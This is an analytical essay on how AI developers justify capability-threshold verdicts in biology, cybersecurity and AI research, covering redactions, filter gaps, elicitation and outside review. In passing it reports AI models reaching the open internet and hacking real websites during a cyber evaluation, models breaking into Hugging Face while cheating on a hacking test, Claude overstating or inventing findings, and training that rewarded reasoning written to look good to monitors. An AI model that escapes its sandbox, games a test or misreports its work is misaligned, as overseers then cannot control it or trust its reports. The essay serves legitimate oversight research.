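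Later verdicts build on earlier ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 made modest gains over Mythos 5, and then that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Comparison is a better argument here than it was for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic has judged the reference model to be below the threshold. But if each model only has to be close to the last, a series of small steps could carry the company past the threshold without any one of them prompting a different verdict. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says that the model did not improve on "several" of the disqualifying weaknesses, which leaves open that it improved on others. METR's (2026) outside testing of Opus 5.5 does not settle the matter, because it concerned the automation of AI research and was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

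### Does OpenAI say what would count as Critical?

In cybersecurity, the published results do support OpenAI's conclusions, and its rating has changed with the evidence. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical, explaining that Sol and a companion model, Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but in testing could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets. A reader could infer that a model that managed such an attack would have changed the rating.

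Astra then did much better. In August 2026, based on a few days of internal test results and experts' assessments, OpenAI stopped ruling out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that it had because, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

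Benchmark scores alone would not have justified that conclusion. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* lists 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits. These scores give conflicting impressions of how reliably the model can write exploits, and the definition of Critical mentions neither benchmark. Astra's working attack on a real browser is far better evidence because it is an example of what the definition describes. The definition refers to "many" systems, though, so OpenAI still had to judge how far a result from one browser generalised.

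The biology verdict on Astra is harder to check, although it comes closer than any other verdict to following the five steps. OpenAI set a numerical threshold for each of four prediction tasks and published Astra's scores, all of which fell below the thresholds. The table compares this verdict with Anthropic's on Mythos 5.1.

| Step | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 is not CB-2 | OpenAI: Astra is not Critical in biology |
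|---|---|---|
| Stated threshold | In words; marks on two automated tests, which do not decide the verdict | In words; preliminary marks on four tests |
| Result below it | No on the automated tests; yes on the experts' scale | Yes on all four, though narrowly on one |
| Test hard enough to matter | Expert red-teaming is close to the real task but subjective | Tests cover design but not the invention of new threats |
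| Elicitation | Helpful-only version with search and research tools, possibly weaker than the final model | Helpful-only version on two of the tests |
| What would have changed the verdict | Four weaknesses named, with no level at which they would cease to disqualify | Implied by the marks, which do not show how many a model would have to pass |

OpenAI's argument is easier to check, while Anthropic's evidence covers more of what a weapons programme would need. Reaching or missing all four of OpenAI's marks would not show whether a model has original ideas. Each company would have a stronger case if it added the other's kind of evidence.

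### How far do the developers' replies go?

One of developers' two main answers to this kind of criticism is that no test or formula can replace judgement across many kinds of evidence. Anthropic points out that its automated tests are short and target particular skills, so they may miss a general improvement that makes all biological research more productive. They also do not reproduce real laboratory conditions. *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk chapter in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. It adds that the verdict on Mythos Preview involved judgement calls because the model had saturated many of the concrete tests.

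This is a good answer to anyone who wants a single decisive score, because CB-2 and Critical describe what people could do with a model in the world, and no exam mark is equivalent to that. But it is a poor answer to a request for reasons, because a developer that relies on judgement can still say which evidence mattered most and what would have changed its decision. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.6 was one sentence long. A developer could, for example, announce that it will treat a model as CB-2 if most of a panel of at least ten specialists give it a 4, or if blinded graders find its ideas as original as a specialist's.

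Many sources of evidence also help less than they seem to if they share the same faults. Red-teamers' reports on one version of Mythos 5.1 were a main source of evidence for all four disqualifying weaknesses. If that version was unusually poor, testers would have overestimated all four.

Another problem with judgement is that the people exercising it work for a company that wants to release the model. Clear thresholds set in advance limit their discretion, but those limits disappear as tests saturate. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), thought Anthropic had made the right decision about that model but that its process was "breaking down" and was not on track to get the answer reliably right for the next generation.

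The other answer is that it matters less whether a model has crossed a threshold if the company applies the safeguards anyway. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model passes a threshold when the relevant protections are already in place. It gave Mythos 5.1 expanded biological safeguards without designating it CB-2. In cybersecurity, OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced abilities only to a group of testers at first.

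This reply is largely convincing for CB-1 and High, since any error is on the side of caution. It does not work for the verdict on Sonnet 4, because Anthropic used the rule-out to justify releasing that model without the stricter safeguards.

The reply works only partly for CB-2, because the precautions do not cover everyone. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser restrictions for approved users. With the 5.2 versions, Anthropic lets organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity apply for that access. Someone who stole the model's weights would also escape any safeguard that depends on screening conversations. In these cases, the model's capabilities and the verdict still matter a great deal.

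A developer that relies on safeguards as a precaution also takes on the burden of proving that they work. That claim, too, depends on a record of failed attempts, in this case attempts to get past the safeguards. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. As with the finding that a model never broke into a network, the value of this one depends on how many people tried, for how long, and how skilled they were.

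## Has withheld information hidden risks larger than those reported?

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for about 11 months, the filters meant to stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons had not run on conversations with outside contractors. A search for jailbreaks could not have found this gap, because nobody needed a jailbreak to get through it. In February, during that period, Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in a published risk report.

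In this case and several others, evidence that came out later, or that only insiders had seen, was more worrying than the published text. Sometimes the company had withheld something it knew. At other times it had tested a model badly or had not noticed a fault in its own systems, so an unredacted report would have had the same gap.

### Eleven months without filters

According to The Next Web, the gap arose because the contractors used the models through separate human feedback platforms, whose traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both the blocking and the logging, so these conversations never reached the staff and systems that look for misuse. Anthropic could find a dangerous one only by going back to the raw transcripts. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges before the gap closed in April 2026.

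Anthropic writes that many of the outside vendors that vetted these people had no screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the people with basic scientific training whom the filters are meant to block. It thinks such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same infrastructure, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because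 most of the conversations were short.

This is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. The evidence depends on Sonnet 5 detecting dangerous requests, which is harder if someone spreads a project over many innocent-looking questions. The red-teaming transcripts are also a weak point, because an attacker employed as a red-teamer would have had a ready excuse to ask about pathogens, and staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. At the usual 5% significance level, finding nothing in 30 is compatible with as many as 34 bad transcripts among the 378.

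Anthropic now says that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its risk rating for that time from "very low" to "low". It is hard to say how large this change is, and Mowshowitz doubts that the ratings have strict definitions.

The February report does not seem to have concealed anything. Somebody at Anthropic presumably knew about the flag, but the people assessing the risk had not considered the platforms, so even the unredacted report would have given no warning. The later delay looks more like withholding. Anthropic closed the gap in April but did not disclose it until August 14, and in the meantime the public still had a verdict that the company had reason to doubt. Anthropic may have spent part of that time searching the transcripts.

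In April 2026, an outsider alerted Anthropic to a separate failure on the same platforms. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that the contractors used the access for biological weapons, and would worry more that they copied the model's answers to train another model.

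Anthropic's willingness to disclose all this counts in its favour. It says it did so partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies may have had no such failures or may not have looked for them.

### One estimate in two versions

The August report also has a section on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which is not a biology or cyber case. METR read both the public and private text of this section, which allows a comparison that outsiders can almost never make for a chapter on weapons.

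The section matters because Anthropic's policy contains an early warning threshold for research speed. A model reaches it if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation is plausibly the reason. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

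In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. According to Brinsa, Anthropic also said there that it thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. The public version omitted both qualifications. Brinsa also reports that METR used figures in the private text to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have described that result more informatively than "less than two".

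The public sentence was accurate on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%. METR's own estimate in the autumn, based on an index of many benchmarks, was about 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Readers who knew the central estimate would have thought that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold, but if told only that the speed-up was below 2, they could easily have imagined 1.3 and concluded that the threshold was some way off.

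The difference matters in practice because Anthropic plans to have protections in place by the time it reaches the threshold. These include ambitious security projects and complete logs of its critical AI development work, which AI would search for threats. Mowshowitz judged in August that the company was not close to finishing them all.

Anthropic also used unreleased models internally, and readers did not have their scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the released models alone could support a less alarming account of steady progress with one jump at Mythos. The internal models' scores rule out that account. Including the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card.

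After reading the private evidence, METR still agreed with Anthropic in its November review that the catastrophic risk was low. They disagreed only about the early warning threshold, and Anthropic had already shifted its position on that earlier in the week. In its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Whether that interpretation is right depends partly on how strictly one reads the threshold. METR estimated that the October speed-up was about twofold and attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. On those figures, AI alone would account for a 1.8-fold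 speed-up, which falls short if automation has to explain the whole doubling. Cotra's reading requires only that automation be a plausible explanation for it. The baseline is also uncertain, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. Readers cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the increase to AI.

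This is the clearest example here of deliberate withholding, because Anthropic had the more informative estimate when it published the less informative one. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable argument for hiding training data and methods, but it is much less convincing for an estimate of just below two, because a competitor couldn't learn from that figure how Anthropic achieved the speed-up.

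Vague wording can also distort readers' sense of the pace of change. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The private August estimate was already close to that figure, but readers who remembered the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" from August might have thought that research had sped up sharply in less than three months.

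METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of the February report with access to non-public material and found a different problem. Anthropic had summarised a staff survey in a way that counted one missing answer as a negative one. The survey was also small, and its questions were too coarse to say much about risk. METR wrote that, with only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the verdict of "very low" risk. It accepted the verdict because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the key fields.

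### Scores that rose when testers tried again

A company can publish an accurate score that badly understates what its model can do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman's 2025 analysis, gives three examples. Meta's concerns cyber and the other two concern AI research, but the same weaknesses in testing could affect any of the domains.

| Test | Developer's first score | Other score | What differed |
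|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: one set of cyber tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers used better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind: its only test of AI research | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | The company later counted several attempts instead of one |
| Anthropic: part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51, from METR | Not explained |

Meta had argued from its results that its model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. The retest invalidated that argument because the model got everything right, and a perfect score is no evidence of a limit on its capabilities. Stein-Perlman still believes the model was not dangerous, but Meta's reasoning was faulty and could have led to the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

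Google DeepMind's score rose because the company changed how it counted. As a rough illustration, if each try had a 0.15 chance of success and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in eight tries would be about 73%, close to the new score. The same model could therefore produce both scores on the same test. Stein-Perlman describes a change in the score but does not mention any change in the verdict.

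Anthropic's RE-Bench scores gave a misleading impression of Claude Sonnet 3.7's capability. The company reported 0.24 for that model and 0.21 for its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6, but METR had earlier got Sonnet 3.6 to score 0.51. The testing method therefore made a difference of 0.30, ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's results. Anthropic's two scores may still be a fair comparison with each other if it tested both models in the same way, but a capability threshold depends on the absolute level. Anthropic did warn that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's, without saying why. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allows that there might be a good reason for this.

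Readers could not have detected these problems from the scores. A model might score 5% because it cannot write the attack, but it might also lack a necessary tool, stop too early, or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Stein-Perlman notes that real users can fix such faults. To tell these explanations apart, readers would need to know which tools the model had and how many attempts it got, and ideally see some of the failed attempts. Companies mostly withheld this information. The discrepancy on RE-Bench became known only because METR had tested the same model on the same tasks and published its result.

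The number of attempts is the easiest of these details to supply. Anthropic had once planned to give models ten tries at each AI research task and to count one success as a pass. It reasoned that a developer could probably raise a model's 10% success rate much higher. A model with that rate would have about a 65% chance of passing with ten independent tries and a 10% chance with one. By the time of Stein-Perlman's analysis, both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving models a single attempt at these tasks.

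None of this shows that the companies knew their scores were too low. Poor elicitation can result from haste or a lack of skill, and testers who never found a better method had no higher score to hide. But the companies did know how they had run their tests, and leaving that out kept specialists from pointing out the errors. Stein-Perlman calls the examples cherry-picked, so they show how large such errors can be but not how common they are. Newer cards sometimes do better. For example, OpenAI reported both one-attempt and four-attempt results for Astra on SRE-Bench.

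### Faults that nobody had noticed

Anthropic wrote that finding the filter gap made it think other similar problems were more likely. Its August report describes several more faults that went unnoticed for a long time.

According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an Anthropic cyber evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review that it began after similar events at OpenAI. Partly because of incidents in cyber evaluations, it raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating and that it made the change to reflect uncertainty. Claude, which reviewed the draft using internal messages, described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company".

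Another fault affected the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic uses to monitor them. If training rewards a model partly for what its reasoning says, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful as a warning. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded reasoning in this way while training several models, including in 5.1% of the training episodes it examined for Mythos Preview. It had believed that it had removed almost all sources of the problem, but later found more.

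These discoveries should make readers less confident in any claim that a safeguard is working, even from companies that have disclosed no failures. A developer that does not know about an exemption can honestly report that its filters cover all traffic. Removing redactions from that report would not expose the error, but checking the live system might.

Some withheld material could still be worse than what Anthropic has published. Claude criticised the full redaction of one incident and called one section of the draft "more reassuring than the full record supports".

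Other redactions leave readers with a fair idea of the danger. Anthropic states publicly that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring of internal AI use, but does not describe them. A METR employee who looked for further weaknesses found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz first took this as good news, then realised it meant the known weaknesses were worse. Readers can draw that conclusion from the public text, and publishing the methods would mainly help people or models trying to avoid the monitoring.

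## Has withheld information shielded exaggerated claims of danger?

A developer that keeps its evidence private can overstate a danger as easily as understate it, and some critics think it gains more by overstating. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. Fierce Network's *Is Anthropic's Mythos a cybersecurity breakthrough, or just 'criti-hype'?* uses the term "criti-hype" for warnings like this, which assume a technology is as powerful as advertised and so help to advertise it.

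The critics suggest several motives. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Anthropic's planned share sale and suggests the company may have been promoting a model that was not ready for release. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested in November 2025 that people who wanted open models regulated out of existence were scaring the public with dubious studies. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* recommends almost entirely discounting AI companies' claims until outsiders can verify them.

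Holding a model back also costs money. The Forum essay quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who thought Anthropic was forgoing a product that could push its revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars, but objects that he gives no source for the figure. A true warning can also be excellent marketing, so neither motive settles whether a particular warning is true, and readers have to judge it by what people could check afterwards.

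### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so that they could repair their software first. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies such risks, told Axios that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". The company's previous public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

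*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made the technical case. One of its tests compared how often two models could turn flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) described this as 181 usable attacks, but left out a qualification that Anthropic had published in a footnote. The target imitated one part of Firefox without the sandbox and other defences that normally contain an intruder. Mozilla had also already patched the flaws. The figure shows a large improvement over the earlier model, but not that Anthropic had 181 ways into a browser that people were using.

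Anthropic withheld nearly everything else. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers exploit them. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". The lack of patches is a strong but temporary reason for secrecy. Anthropic promised to publish the documents behind the specific flaws in the post within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the people responsible for the software.

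In the meantime, Anthropic published a hash of each document, which is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file, or find a different file that gives the same hash. When Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that exact document in April, so it cannot invent its evidence later. Until then, readers cannot judge the quality of the evidence or tell whether it concerns something catastrophic or trivial. As Anthropic acknowledges, the files could be empty.

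### Were the flaws real, and were they serious?

The best-known sceptical test came from curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a Mythos report on the code in May. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

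Anthropic had better results from the reviewers it hired. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reported on 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical and that people had since examined. About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, compared Claude's ratings with those of the software's maintainers in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

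| Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors hired by Anthropic, April | 198 reports | Same severity as Claude's rating in 89% |
| Six security firms and sometimes Anthropic, May | 1,752 flaws rated high or critical by Mythos | 90.6% real; 62.4% high or critical |
| Maintainers, about five months after launch | Findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated | 51.3% high or critical, against 91.5% by Claude's rating |
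| The curl team, May | Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities | One real vulnerability, of low severity |

The groups judged different findings, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, Claude rated flaws too highly, and the 89% agreement that Anthropic published in April did not predict later results well. Maintainers may be biased toward lower ratings, because a serious rating means urgent work and an embarrassing announcement.

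The claim of thousands of serious flaws still holds after the correction. By May, Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as high or critical. If the flaws that people checked were typical, nearly 3,900 of these would still count as high or critical at the rate Anthropic's reviewers found, and well over 2,000 would at the maintainers' lower rate.

"Tens of thousands" is harder to support. By November 2, Anthropic had listed 37,966 candidate flaws found by its Claude models, not only Mythos (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% to be valid. Readers can't apply that rate to the whole list, because Anthropic sends the most serious candidates for review first. "Valid" also includes flaws already reported by someone else and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

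### Why so few patches?

By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. The proportion was similar in May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it instead of releasing details.

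Anthropic's explanation is that volunteers cannot keep up and that some have asked it to slow down. Stenberg, who has no reason to flatter Anthropic, describes the same overload. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, and on October 26 it began handling minor ones in public to share the work.

But curl's experience also supports the sceptics' explanation that many of the findings do not matter much. In November another Anthropic service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The last was so wrong that following its advice would have created a vulnerability. Anthropic had not exaggerated the danger much here, since its own analysis rated 44 of the 45 as low severity.

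Garrity also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent. Its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202 as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicates. Garrity took the withdrawals as a reason to doubt the high rate of valid findings, but some withdrawals may be compatible with that rate, because Anthropic counts a flaw as valid even if someone else reported it first. Outsiders could count the withdrawals only because Anthropic keeps the hash of every withdrawn finding in the ledger and marks it as withdrawn. A company that wanted to hide its failures would have designed the ledger differently, but careless bookkeeping still makes the totals hard to use.

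### What happened when others used the model

Curl is a narrow basis for judging Mythos because it is a single, heavily tested program. Other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in it over the previous eight to ten months and had probably found the easiest bugs. Stenberg allowed that Mythos might do much better on other programs, and it did on Firefox. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release while testing the model, more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6 for an earlier release. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits other AI models, and says that only months earlier, open-source projects had mostly regarded AI-written bug reports as a nuisance.

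Curl also had more flaws than the first scan suggested. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) describes a later release that fixed 18 flaws, four of medium severity and 14 low, which a community effort had found after Mythos found its one. Mythos had missed flaws, which counts against its reputation but doesn't support the view that AI has changed little. By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and Stenberg writes that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports the project had received in recent months.

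Wider data support the same conclusion. Epoch AI (2026) counted high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 large organisations and open-source projects. The count reached about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI cautions that people were also looking harder for flaws, and the count does not separate Mythos's contribution from that of other models.

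### Was Mythos ahead of everyone else?

The UK AI Security Institute independently tested Claude Mythos Preview on practice targets. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

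Mythos's lead was short, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack within about a month, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos was probably not "a breakthrough specific to one model", as quoted in Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). The institute reported that a newer version of Mythos later succeeded in six of ten attempts and finished a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. With only ten attempts each, the difference between six and three could easily be luck.

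Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available, which weakens any suggestion that only Anthropic had a model too dangerous to sell. Anthropic had not quite suggested this, since it warned from the start that other companies would soon have similar models. Schneier later went further, writing that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. That is a fair reading of the May tests but too strong for April, when the institute had found Mythos ahead of every model it had tested.

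Sceptics also cited a study by AISLE, a company with its own AI security product, in which small, cheap models identified the same flaws as Mythos. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an analysis by a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses), argues that the small models had been given hints. It is much easier to recognise a flaw in a passage someone has pointed out than to find it in a large program. When another company, Semgrep, removed the hints, even leading models failed. AISLE had as much commercial interest in its result as Anthropic had in its own, and the details of its method mattered just as much.

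Most of the capability that Anthropic claimed in April has therefore been confirmed. The severity ratings now look too high, and Mythos looks less unusual than it first did. It is still unclear whether a general release in April would have caused serious harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the usual rate. But people had disclosed these flaws, mostly so that others could fix them, so the figure is weak evidence of what attackers would find with the same model and keep secret.

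The strongest evidence that such models can do real damage comes from an accident at another company, OpenAI. In July, it disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. According to Epoch AI, the models combined at least three previously unknown flaws. Because they broke into a real company's systems, the incident can't be dismissed as a demonstration on an undefended practice network.

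### The espionage report of November 2025

Five months before Mythos, Anthropic made a claim that outsiders found even harder to check. It reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

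Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations search their own records for the same intruder. Security companies routinely publish them to help defenders. Anthropic may have had reasons to withhold some, such as protecting victims or its detection methods. It also said the attackers relied mainly on widely available tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces, but neither point explains why it published none.

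Anthropic also had to correct its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error greatly exaggerated how far the attack exceeded human speed. But the company volunteered that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, which is some evidence that the report was not meant as advertising.

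It is still unclear whether the central figure of 80% to 90% is accurate, because only Anthropic has the records behind it. The campaign does not seem typical of later attacks. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) found that most AI-enabled attacks it could observe in the first half of 2026 added to existing methods and were not fully autonomous. This is evidence about how common such attacks were, and it neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's account of one of them.

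### GPT-2

People suspected AI companies of using danger as publicity before any of these models existed. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and declined to release the largest version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. Many researchers accused the company of seeking headlines and pointed out that they could not test its claims without the model. OpenAI released larger versions in stages over the following months. By August, two graduate students had built and published their own copy. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

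The warning turned out to be exaggerated for GPT-2. Convincing machine-written spam came later, with much better models. OpenAI had presented the staged release partly as an experiment in caution, and it completed the release within nine months. Critics could then examine what had been withheld, as they eventually could with the Mythos flaws.

### Does a high biology score mean real help for a novice?

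A software patch can prove that a danger was real, but biology has no equivalent. Sceptics argue that exam scores exaggerate the danger, because answering questions about an experiment is very different from carrying it out. A laboratory trial can test this objection directly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues in February 2026, describes the largest such trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. The participants attempted five tasks that together represent part of the work of producing a virus in a laboratory. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

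Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

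*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from the same month in which novices worked only at a computer, found a much larger effect. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The sceptics had predicted roughly this gap between four times and 1.4 times. A developer that had only the computer study would have had an honest but misleading reason for alarm.

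So few people finished in either group of the laboratory trial that it would usually have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The result therefore does not show that the models were useless, although some readers have a strong incentive to take it that way. For a typical task, the plausible effects range from hindering participants to improving their performance more than two and a half times. The trial is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists. It does not settle whether those models offered a modest benefit, and it provides little evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

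### Is "cannot rule out" a claim of danger?

A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a capability is literally saying that it does not know whether the model has it. The phrase is as compatible with a 3% chance that the model is dangerous as with a 60% chance. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a precautionary High rating in July 2025, it acknowledged that the evidence was not definitive. The laboratory trial, which ran that same summer, is consistent with that acknowledgment. Critics who call the rating hype are objecting as if OpenAI had claimed definitive evidence of danger.

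The phrase is still somewhat informative. Developers usually use it when a model has done too well to be cleared by the tests that cleared earlier models, and doing well is at least weak evidence of the capability. The uncertainty can also give way to a finding within weeks, as it did in OpenAI's cyber verdict on GPT-6 Astra. In biology, where the decisive tests are slow or impossible, it has lasted far longer.

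Anthropic, by contrast, made a positive claim when it wrote that Mythos *could* find and exploit unknown flaws in major systems, and it owed the public evidence for that claim. When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a danger, the public instead needs to know how likely the developer thinks the danger is and which result would change its mind. If the developer doesn't disclose this, it can benefit from the headlines the phrase attracts and, if the danger never appears, point out that it only said it was unsure.

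## What can outside reviewers who see the withheld material establish?

Readers may suspect a developer of hiding a danger or of advertising one, but the evidence that could settle the matter is often redacted. External reviewers with private access can read it. They usually may not repeat what they find, but they can tell the public whether it would change a reader's view of the conclusion. METR did this for several Anthropic documents between October 2025 and November 2026. Outsiders can check much less of its latest work than of its first review.

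### Four questions about a redaction

Anthropic's pilot report of 2025 dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company gave METR both the original text and the edited one, and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) uses four criteria:

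- Scope: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public.
- Balance: whether the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any of the cuts bears on a point where METR disagrees with the report.

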